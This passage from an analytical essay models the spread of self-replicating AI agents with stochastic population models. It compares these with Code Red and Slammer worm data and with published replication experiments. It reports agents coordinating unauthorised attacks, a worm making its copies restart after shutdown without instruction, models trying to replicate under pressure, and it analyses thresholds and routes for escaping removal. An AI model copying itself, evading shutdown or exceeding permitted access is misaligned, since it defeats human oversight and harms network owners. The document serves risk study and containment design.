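With n copies running, the mean wait for the next one is K/(λn(K − n)) = 1/(λn) + 1/(λ(K − n)). The first term is the mean wait in a Yule process, and the second is the extra time needed to find a free machine. Both terms have the same sum as n runs from 1 to K − 1, so filling all K machines takes exactly twice as long on average as a Yule process takes to reach K copies. For a thousand machines, this is 21.6 days instead of 10.8. Finding the last free machine takes as long on average as finding the first, because 999 copies looking for one free machine have the same chance of success as one copy looking for any of 999.

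If copies also disappear at rate μ, growth stops when each copy makes one successor on average. This happens at n = K(1 − 1/R), so at R = 2 the population levels off with half of the machines occupied. It then fluctuates around that level until, by chance, every copy disappears. Ovaskainen and Meerson (2010), in *Stochastic models of population extinction*, explain that this is certain to happen eventually, but the average time it takes grows exponentially with the carrying capacity. With 100 machines, R = 2 and a mean lifetime of two days per copy, a standard approximation gives an average of more than half a million years.

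Strong shocks to the whole population greatly shorten the average time to extinction. That time then grows only as a power of the carrying capacity, according to classical results that Ovaskainen and Meerson review. One source is Lande's *Risks of Population Extinction from Demographic and Environmental Stochasticity and Random Catastrophes*. A provider's ban or a common patch would therefore endanger an established population of AI copies far more than separate removals would. The half-million-year figure also assumes that copies can reoccupy a machine after defenders have cleaned it. If administrators fixed each machine as they cleaned it, the supply of vulnerable machines would run out much sooner.

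### Code Red and Slammer

Computer worms provide real data on self-copying programs with limited targets. Staniford and colleagues fitted the logistic equation to the number of Code Red probes that reached one organisation, the Chemical Abstracts Service, in each hour of 19 July 2001. They assumed that all infected servers spread the worm at the same rate, that none recovered and that nobody installed a fix during the outbreak. The fit gave λ = 1.8 per hour, a doubling time of 23 minutes. The model described the data reasonably well, and the worm had found most of its targets before it stopped spreading at midnight.

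They counted probes because the number of infected machines seen at one site lags behind the true number. An infected machine may take hours to try a particular address, but the total number of probes arriving there is proportional to the number of machines sending them. Investigators who counted AI copies by the machines that had contacted their site would see the same lag.

*Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms* (Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, 2005) reports that the corrected version of the Code Red worm infected more than 359,000 machines in less than 14 hours. Starting from one infected machine and using the fitted rate, the logistic model takes 7.4 hours on average to reach half that number. The standard deviation is 43 minutes, so early luck could have delayed the outbreak but would probably not have given defenders an extra day.

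Deterministic equations leave out this early luck, so Sellke and colleagues use a Galton–Watson process. Each infected machine tries M addresses in total, and each address belongs to a vulnerable machine with probability p. The number of machines that each infected machine infects has a binomial distribution with mean Mp, so extinction is certain if M is at most 1/p.

For Code Red, about 360,000 of the 4.3 billion addresses belonged to vulnerable servers, so 1/p was 11,930. For Slammer, a 2003 worm with about 120,000 potential targets, it was 35,791. The threshold depends on the total number of attempts, not their speed, but speed does determine the copying rate. At six attempts per second, which Sellke and colleagues use as an illustration, a Code Red server would find 1.8 vulnerable machines per hour, which agrees with the rate Staniford and colleagues had fitted.

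Sellke and colleagues used the same calculation to design a defence. A network would count the different addresses each machine contacts over several weeks and take the machine offline for inspection when it reached a limit. With a limit of 10,000, an outbreak of Code Red from ten infected machines would reach 58 machines on average, with a standard deviation of 45, and would stay below 360 with 99% probability. Few ordinary users would notice the limit. Among 1,645 machines at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 97% contacted fewer than 100 addresses in 30 days, and the busiest contacted about 4,000.

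This defence depends on most of the worm's attempts failing. Code Red made almost 12,000 random attempts for each success, but an AI agent could choose its targets by reading network documentation or search results. If one contact in a hundred led to a new copy, a limit of 10,000 contacts would still allow each copy to make a hundred more. Something else would then have to limit the spread, such as a shortage of servers with the hardware to run the model.

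### Cooperation and the population threshold

Competition lowers the copying rate as a population grows, but cooperation can raise it. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka cite an incident in which OpenAI's agents set up a message board to share findings about vulnerabilities and coordinate unauthorised attacks on outside systems. If larger groups of agents are better at breaking into machines, a population that would shrink when small might grow when large. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Clyde Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

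For agents that cooperate, Crawley and Tanaka replace the fixed success probability q in their growth equation with p(N), which depends on the number of units N:

τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ].

All N units work on one joint attempt, which lasts τ on average. If it succeeds, it adds κN units on average. A fraction μ of the population disappears during the attempt. These symbols correspond to the earlier terms as follows, taking a unit to be a working copy.

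| Their expression | Meaning in the earlier terms |
|---|---|
| κp(N)/τ | Copying rate at population size N |
| μ/τ | Removal rate |
| κp(N)/μ | Reproduction number R at population size N |
| p_crit = μ/κ | Success probability at which R = 1 |

The population grows when p(N) is above p_crit and shrinks when it is below. To find where p(N) crosses p_crit, Crawley and Tanaka derive p(N) by treating an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions.

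1. A deeper search solves more cases. Each small increase in depth solves the same fraction of the cases that were still unsolved, so the failure probability falls exponentially with depth, at a rate ρ.
2. The tree has B branches at each step, so the work needed grows as B to the power of the depth. Multiplying the work by a given factor therefore adds a fixed amount of depth.
3. Together these steps make the failure probability proportional to the work raised to the power −β, where β = ρ/ln B.
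4. The copies divide the search and pool their discoveries, so the useful work is proportional to N.

If p_ref is the success probability of a group of N_ref copies, then

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^{−β}.

Setting p(N) equal to p_crit and solving for N gives the critical population size:

N_crit = N_ref [(1 − p_ref)/(1 − p_crit)]^{1/β}.

In their example, a laboratory tests 16 copies and finds a success probability of 0.10, but growth requires 0.20. The collaboration gain β is 0.035, so each doubling of the population cuts the failure probability by 2.4%. The failure probability has to fall from 0.9 to 0.8, which takes nearly five doublings, so the critical population is N_crit = 16 × (0.9/0.8)^{1/0.035} ≈ 463.

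| Copies | Success probability | Reproduction number R |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | 0.5 |
| 100 | 16% | 0.8 |
| 463 | 20% | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 28% | 1.4 |

The laboratory would see the tested group shrink and might conclude that the agent can't sustain itself, even though a group of 500 copies would grow. Crawley and Tanaka therefore recommend that developers increase the number of deployed agents gradually and measure how success changes with group size. They also recommend repeating these measurements for each new generation of models, because more capable agents would have a lower threshold.

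The threshold exists only because copies disappear. In an unchecked population, cooperation makes the later growth faster but doesn't affect whether the spread starts.

### What chance adds to the threshold

The equation of Crawley and Tanaka is deterministic, so a population of 462 always shrinks and one of 464 always grows. We can get extinction probabilities by assuming instead that cooperation raises each copy's own chance of success but copies still appear and disappear one at a time, as in the linear birth–death process. The reproduction number at population size N is p(N)/0.20. The chance of lasting growth is then about 12% for 400 initial copies, 48% for 463, 72% for 500 and 99% for 600.

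Ovaskainen and Meerson credit the ecologist Brian Dennis with showing in 1989 that, near the threshold, the extinction probability depends strongly on the initial population size. Dennis later considered the chance that a population falls to some low size before it reaches a high one. Plotted against initial size, this chance has its inflection point at the deterministic threshold, a result that *Allee effects in stochastic populations* also reports. The chance therefore changes fastest at the threshold, but a population that starts on either side can still grow or die out.

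Extending the formula for p(N) down to a single founder gives a success probability below 1% and a reproduction number of 0.04. The probability that the founder's line grows past 463 copies by luck is less than one in 10^30. Meerson and Sasorov (2008), in *Noise driven unlimited population growth*, show that a rare, large chance fluctuation is enough to set off unlimited growth in a population that a deterministic equation would keep at a stable size. In *Colonization of a territory by a stochastic population* (2015), a slow supply of immigrants keeps a small population going until a fluctuation carries it over the threshold, after which it grows almost deterministically. Repeated escapes of an AI agent could supply new copies in the same way, but in the example above the wait would be extremely long unless many copies escaped at about the same time.

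Changes in shared conditions are a more plausible way for copies to cross the threshold. *Pushed beyond the brink* (2014) shows that random environmental changes can push a small population above the threshold as well as a large one below it. If a newly published software flaw briefly doubled every copy's chance of success, 100 copies in the example would have a reproduction number of about 1.6 instead of 0.8. They could then pass the threshold of 463 before administrators fixed the flaw, and keep growing afterwards.

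The deterministic equation has a further problem when copies succeed or fail together, because it follows only the mean population. Copies do so in each attempt in the model of Crawley and Tanaka, and in the good and bad generations of Smith and Wilkinson. Suppose κ = 1 and μ = 0.2, which gives the same p_crit of 0.20. A successful attempt multiplies the population by 1.8, and a failed one by 0.8. At a success probability of 20%, the mean stays constant, but the average logarithm of these factors is −0.06, so a typical population shrinks by about 6% per attempt.

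The average logarithm is positive only if the success probability exceeds 27.5%, which requires about 7,800 copies instead of 463 under the same formula for p(N). The difference is smaller if each attempt changes the population less. With κ = 0.1 and μ = 0.02, the typical population starts growing at about 615 copies, because luck averages out over many small gains and losses. The published threshold is therefore too low for a population that depends on a few large joint successes.

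### How the threshold could move or disappear

Crawley and Tanaka describe their model as a toy. Its most important assumption for growth at large sizes is that a success adds κN copies. This fits a flaw that opens a whole data centre, where every existing copy can set up new ones at once. If a success opens only one server, with room for a fixed number of copies, a, then the average gain per attempt is at most a, while the loss is μN. The population then can't keep growing beyond a/μ, however well its members cooperate.

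The assumption that useful work is proportional to N requires copies to search different branches of the tree. Copies with the same weights might instead duplicate each other's work, as the first version of Code Red did. Crawley and Tanaka consider several alternatives, keeping the other numbers in their example unchanged:

- If work grows as N^0.72, the threshold rises from 463 to about 1,714.
- If work levels off at large sizes because of a bottleneck in communication, the threshold is about 550. If β is also below about 0.026, no population can grow.
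- If large groups get in each other's way so badly that total work falls, growth is possible only between about 761 and 2,610 copies.

They also assume that a sufficiently deep search almost always succeeds, so p(N) approaches one as the population grows. But some networks may have no way in that the agents could find. If no group could succeed more than 15% of the time, a population that needs a 20% success rate to sustain itself would shrink at every size.

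The loss fraction μ may not be constant. It might rise with N, because thousands of copies produce more suspicious traffic than ten, and defenders who discover one copy can look for others like it. Crawley and Tanaka suggest this as an extension of the model. Cooperating copies might also warn each other about defenders, which would lower μ and the threshold. Machines could also run short, and κ would then fall as the population grew.

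Even if the assumptions hold, the threshold is very sensitive to β, because 1/β is an exponent. Crawley and Tanaka fitted β to OpenAI's published results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents based on its GPT-5.6 Sol model. On SEC-Bench Pro, a test of writing working exploits for known software flaws, the estimates ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning effort the agents used. With the other values in the example unchanged, these estimates give thresholds from about 90 to 1,800 copies. Each estimate comes from only three group sizes, and the test did not involve setting up new agents.

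OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published results on cybersecurity tasks only cover groups of up to 16. Many curves could fit those results and still differ widely at 10,000 agents. To find out whether a threshold exists, researchers would have to measure how often groups of several hundred agents succeed in setting up working copies, and how quickly those copies disappear.

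## Replication experiments compared with the Yule process

An experiment could contradict several predictions of the Yule process. While free machines are plentiful, the average number of copies should grow exponentially. The final number of copies should vary widely between runs of equal length that start from one founder, with a standard deviation about as large as the mean. A copy of a copy should replicate at the same rate as the founder.

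A full test would need many runs from a single founder, equally difficult targets, and a record of when each copy appeared. No published experiment has all of these. The experiment by Guan and colleagues comes closest, because they released their worm 15 times under the same conditions.

### The growth of the worm

Each run began with one agent on an attacking machine, connected to a network of 33 other hosts. Guan and colleagues had planted at least one exploitable weakness on every host and installed no active defences. They let the worm run unattended for seven days, and it copied itself to 20.4 hosts on average. The average grew linearly at first and then more slowly, and the worm took about five days to reach half the network.

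The worm's growth was not exponential. Its mean population after seven days was 21.4, counting the founder. A Yule process with that mean would double every 38 hours and make only about eight new copies by day five, half as many as the worm made. Logistic growth doesn't fit well either. A logistic curve that reached half of the network on day five would reach about 26 hosts by day seven, instead of 20.

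Reaching half of the network in five days requires about 3.3 new hosts per day. If growth was linear from the start, the founder alone was making copies at that rate. By day five, 17 or 18 copies together were making no more than that, so the rate per copy had fallen to about a seventeenth of its initial value. Only half of the hosts were still free by then, which explains a factor of two, so something else must explain the rest of the drop.

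Guan and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the size of the network and to the hosts that were hardest to exploit. Their data support this, since the worm succeeded in 141 of 183 attempts on the ten easiest hosts but only 56 of 460 on the ten hardest. As the easy hosts ran out, the chance that an attempt would succeed fell by a factor of up to about six.

They do not explain why growth was linear from the beginning, but the design of the worm suggests some possible reasons:

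- **Reserved targets.** A copy reserves a host before attacking it, so that no two copies attack the same one. This avoids wasted work while hosts are plentiful. Near the end of an average run, though, 21 copies had only 12 or 13 hosts left to attack, so at least eight copies at a time had nothing to do.
- **Pooled computing.** To run all 15 experiments at once, the researchers served every copy from 30 shared graphics processors, enough for about ten simultaneous requests per experiment. If each copy sent one request at a time, this would slow a population of twenty but hardly one of five, so it is a poor explanation for the first days.
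- **Shared passwords.** When one copy found a password, all the others could use it. This works in the opposite direction, because it makes later hosts easier to enter. It also means that copies did not succeed independently.

The runs included about a thousand attempts in total, or 66 per run. The copies in an average run operated for a combined total of roughly 86 days, so each copy made less than one attempt per day on average. The founder would have needed to make attempts more often than this average to reach the early pace of 3.3 successes per day. Copies therefore seem to have made attempts less often as the population grew, as well as failing more often. Harder hosts could cause both, since the worm may have spent longer on each one.

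### Differences between runs

The runs also varied much less than a Yule process predicts. With a mean of 21.4 copies, the geometric law gives a standard deviation of 20.9. Guan and colleagues report 20.4 ± 3.2 hosts, but do not define the "±".

The "±" can't be the standard error of the mean. The paper reports the deepest generation in each run as 5.1 ± 1.1. If 1.1 were a standard error, the standard deviation would be 4.3, which is impossible for numbers between zero and seven that average 5.1. The "±" is probably the standard deviation, in which case the number of copies varied between runs about 15% as much as the geometric law predicts. If it were half the width of a 95% confidence interval, the standard deviation of the number of copies would be 5.8, which is still far smaller than the law predicts.

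The 33-host limit explains much of this difference, since a lucky run cannot grow to a hundred copies. A random version of logistic growth with the same limit and mean has a standard deviation of about 8, but the observed standard deviation of 3.2 is still less than half of that.

A standard deviation of 3.2 also means that every founder spread. With 15 runs, no run could be more than 11.6 hosts from the mean, so each reached at least nine hosts. In a Yule process with this mean, 35% of runs would reach fewer than nine, and the chance that all 15 reach at least nine is below 0.2%. With the limit on hosts, that chance is about 15%. Founders could still fail occasionally, since even an 18% failure rate would leave a 5% chance of no failures in 15 runs.

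The runs were probably similar because they all used the same hosts. The worm took over three of the hosts in every run and two others in only one run each. If each host were exploited independently, with the frequency seen across the 15 runs, the number of exploited hosts would have a standard deviation of about 2.2. Guan and colleagues report 23.1 ± 3.9, so the runs varied somewhat more than this, as expected if early luck or shared passwords helped some of them. But after a week, the total depended mainly on which hosts the worm could exploit.

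The first few copies would provide a fairer test, because chance matters most at that stage and the network is still nearly empty. In a Yule process, the time to reach five copies has a standard deviation equal to 57% of its mean. Researchers could extract these times from the growth curves that the paper includes for each run.

### How long a copy takes

A Yule process has a constant copying rate, so its waiting times are exponential. In the tests by Air and colleagues, a successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes, which is much more regular than an exponential distribution would produce. If the times were exponential with a mean of 45 minutes, about half would be under 30 minutes and a quarter over an hour.

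But the wait for a new copy also includes failed attempts. Suppose that every attempt takes equally long, succeeds with probability p, and does no harm if it fails. The standard deviation of the wait is then √(1 − p) times its mean, whereas an exponential wait has a standard deviation equal to its mean. The ratio is 0.44 for Claude Opus 4.6, which succeeds 81% of the time, and 0.97 for an agent that succeeds 6% of the time. The Yule process therefore describes an unreliable agent better than a reliable one, because most of the unreliable agent's wait consists of repeated failures.

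Air and colleagues also timed the chain of three replications by the smaller Qwen model, Qwen3.6-27B. The chain ran on four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or 54 minutes per copy. The researchers started the first agent with a single prompt and then did not intervene. The chain shows that a copy of a copy can replicate, but one chain is not enough to measure how much the times vary. Each step also had only one target, so the chain was never a growing population.

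### Small devices and a ceiling of eight

Most AI models capable of replication need expensive hardware. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) examines whether cheap internet-connected devices could be enough for replication. Zhou and Freeman, who work at Anthropic, expect a replicator on such devices to be hard to shut down but slow to replicate, with a doubling time of days. In their tests, a model with nine billion parameters got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

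The researchers also tested the full sequence of steps. Saxton's *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (2026) reports that the model GLM-5.2 reached all eight emulated Android devices on a closed network in four of five trials. *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, adds that it reached seven devices in the fifth.

These five results are almost identical, but they can't be used to test the geometric law, because a population that fills every available device ends at nearly the same size in every trial, however much its early growth varied. The timing of the first few copies would again be more informative.

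The test also made spreading easier than it would be elsewhere. Saxton explains that the devices had a debugging connection that required no password, so Zhou and Freeman treat the results as an upper bound. They say, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator." Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also reports that the researchers had removed some security steps.

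Critics object that this was not self-replication because the controlling model ran elsewhere, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). 量子位 describes GLM-5.2 as spreading a separate model with eight billion parameters. If that smaller model could not continue the spread without GLM-5.2, the eight installations were not working copies. In that case, only one agent was making installations, and their number would grow linearly even with unlimited devices.

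Zhou and Freeman find that models with up to 30 billion parameters can complete many individual steps but make mistakes when they combine them. They forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Saxton tested a model with one billion parameters on a home computer with 4 GB of memory. It generated text faster than Saxton could read, but it was unreliable. When asked to switch on a light that was not on its list of permitted devices, it issued the command instead of refusing. A four-billion-parameter version did not fit in memory alongside the computer's normal work. Many models could run on devices like this without being able to copy themselves.

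Slow replicators are also more vulnerable to removal. Suppose the population doubles every three days without removals, so λ = 0.23 per day. The mean population after ten days is only ten copies. If copies last less than 4.3 days on average, every line eventually dies out. At the 53-minute doubling time in Palisade's simulation, the threshold is 76 minutes.

### Success from one generation to the next

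The experiments differ on whether later generations copy themselves as well as the founder. Air and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-122B, a larger model that also copied its own weights, at three successive steps. Excluding refusals, it succeeded in 19% of runs at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third.

If the copying rate kept halving with each generation, while every parent kept its own rate, the population would eventually fall behind any exponential curve. But each step used a different target with a different weakness, so the observed decline could reflect harder targets rather than weaker copies. The first figure is also imprecise, because nine successes in 47 runs are compatible with a true rate between 10% and 33%.

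The agents gained full control of the target in 94% of runs at the second step, up from 64% at the first. But only about one in ten of those break-ins led to a working installation, compared with three in ten at the first step. The agents had trouble copying and starting the model. Air and colleagues conclude that replicas mostly kept their abilities, which fits the break-in results better than the installation results. Using the same target at every step would show whether the copies had become worse at installation.

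The family trees from Guan and colleagues' worm suggest that all generations performed about equally well. If every copy has the same rate at any moment, each new copy is equally likely to descend from any existing copy, and the expected shape of the family tree doesn't depend on how fast the population grows. With 21 copies, the deepest generation would be about the fifth on average, with a standard deviation of about one, and one or two runs in 15 would reach a seventh. Guan and colleagues report an average deepest generation of 5.1 ± 1.1, and two of their runs reached a seventh.

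The worm's growth therefore contradicts the Yule process, while the depth of its family trees agrees with it. A cause that slowed all copies at the same time, such as a shortage of easy hosts, would produce this combination. If descendants had been much worse at copying than their ancestors, the trees would have been shallower. However, this test could miss a modest decline in copying ability from one generation to the next.

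Later generations can also copy themselves more successfully than earlier ones. 量子位 reports that in Zhou and Freeman's experiments, passing notes about past problems from one generation to the next raised the installation success rate from 45% to as much as 84%. If attempts took equally long, this would nearly double the copying rate. Growth would then be faster than exponential until the notes stopped raising the success rate.

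The branching model in *EVOMAL* describes a malicious skill spreading among coding agents that already exist, so it does not show whether an agent's own descendants keep its copying rate.

### Founders that cannot or will not copy

Air and colleagues' results differ so much between models that the choice of founder could matter more than chance. The Claude and GPT models in the table installed Qwen's weights because they have no access to their own.

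| Model | Runs | Refusals | Success in the other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 1 | 0 of 25 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 of 31 (13%) |
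| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 of 48 (33%) |

A model that fails every trial may still be able to replicate. If GPT-5.1 had a true success rate of 3%, it would fail 85 times in a row about 8% of the time. If each attempt took 45 minutes and the agent was never removed, it would make its first copy after 25 hours on average. Any success rate above zero is enough for unchecked spread, and ruling out a rate of 1% with 95% confidence would take about 300 failures in a row.

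The effect of refusals on the spread depends on whether copies given the same prompt tend to respond the same way. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of its runs, but Air and colleagues used 22 versions of the instructions, so its refusals may depend on the wording. In the three-step chain, each replica received the same prompt as the first agent. If wording mainly determines whether a model refuses, the descendants of a founder that accepts the task will probably accept it too. The spread then either never begins or proceeds almost without refusals. If each copy instead had an independent 62% chance of refusing permanently, refusals would reduce the number of working copies to 38% of installations on average.

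Earlier studies also found large differences between models. Pan, Dai and colleagues reported that 11 of 32 AI systems could copy themselves. Air and colleagues note that one of these, based on Qwen2.5-32B, succeeded 70% of the time when it already had access to the target machine. They also cite Zhang and colleagues (2025), who found that more than half of the models they tested tried to replicate when they were under operational pressure and controlled a computing cluster. A founder must be both able and willing to copy itself, so none of these figures alone gives the share of founders that would spread.

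In 2025, the AI Security Institute found that leading models were already good at obtaining computing power but struggled to install themselves on it and keep their access. Such results quickly become outdated. Claude Opus's score on the same task rose from 6% to 81% between models released nine months apart. An analyst who doesn't know which model has escaped could estimate c, the chance that the founder is incapable, from the share of models that are incapable. An estimate based on 2025 models would now be much too high.

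### Removal under active defence

No experiment has measured how quickly defenders would remove copies. The researchers tested undefended machines or removed some security steps, so the removal rate μ was close to zero by design. The results therefore can't be used to estimate the extinction probability μ/λ.

Much of the outside criticism concerns this gap. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly compares Palisade's test environments to "soft jelly" and expects a less alarming outcome on a company network with even moderate monitoring. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes experts who worry more about criminals using such agents than about AI spreading on its own. A criminal could relaunch the agent after every failure, so even a high chance of extinction for each founder would offer limited protection.

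Guan and colleagues removed copies in one run, after they had accidentally packaged a file containing the network's administrator passwords with the worm. The worm found the passwords and spread very quickly. After 80 hours, the researchers tried to stop every copy but missed one, which still had the passwords and spread through the network again. They excluded this run from their main results. It shows that a single mass removal achieves little if one working copy survives, although nobody was trying to remove that copy as it spread again.

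In two other runs, the worm set its copies to restart automatically if someone stopped them, without being instructed to. Shutting down such a copy would only pause it, so counting the shutdown as a removal would overestimate μ.

Depending on the missing removal rate, extinction could be unlikely or certain. As an illustration, if the worm kept up its initial pace of about 3.3 copies per day, 3% of lines would die out with an average copy lifetime of ten days, 30% with a lifetime of one day, and all of them with a lifetime of seven hours. The experiments are compatible with all of these cases.

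The time needed to find targets is also largely unknown. Guan and colleagues made every host vulnerable, but in a real network vulnerable machines would be scattered among secure ones. Their main experiments also did not require a copy to set up its own language model. In a separate test on hosts with graphics processors, the worm set up a copy with its own model in 22 of 32 attempts, and an ordinary copy that relied on existing processors in 30 of 32. Those tests began with full access to each host, so they leave out the time and risk of breaking in.

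To estimate μ, researchers would have to run the same agent on a network with working defences and record when each copy starts and stops. They would need to include the lines that die out after one or two copies, because omitting them would overstate growth. They would also need to note which copies stop together, to distinguish shared shocks from separate removals.
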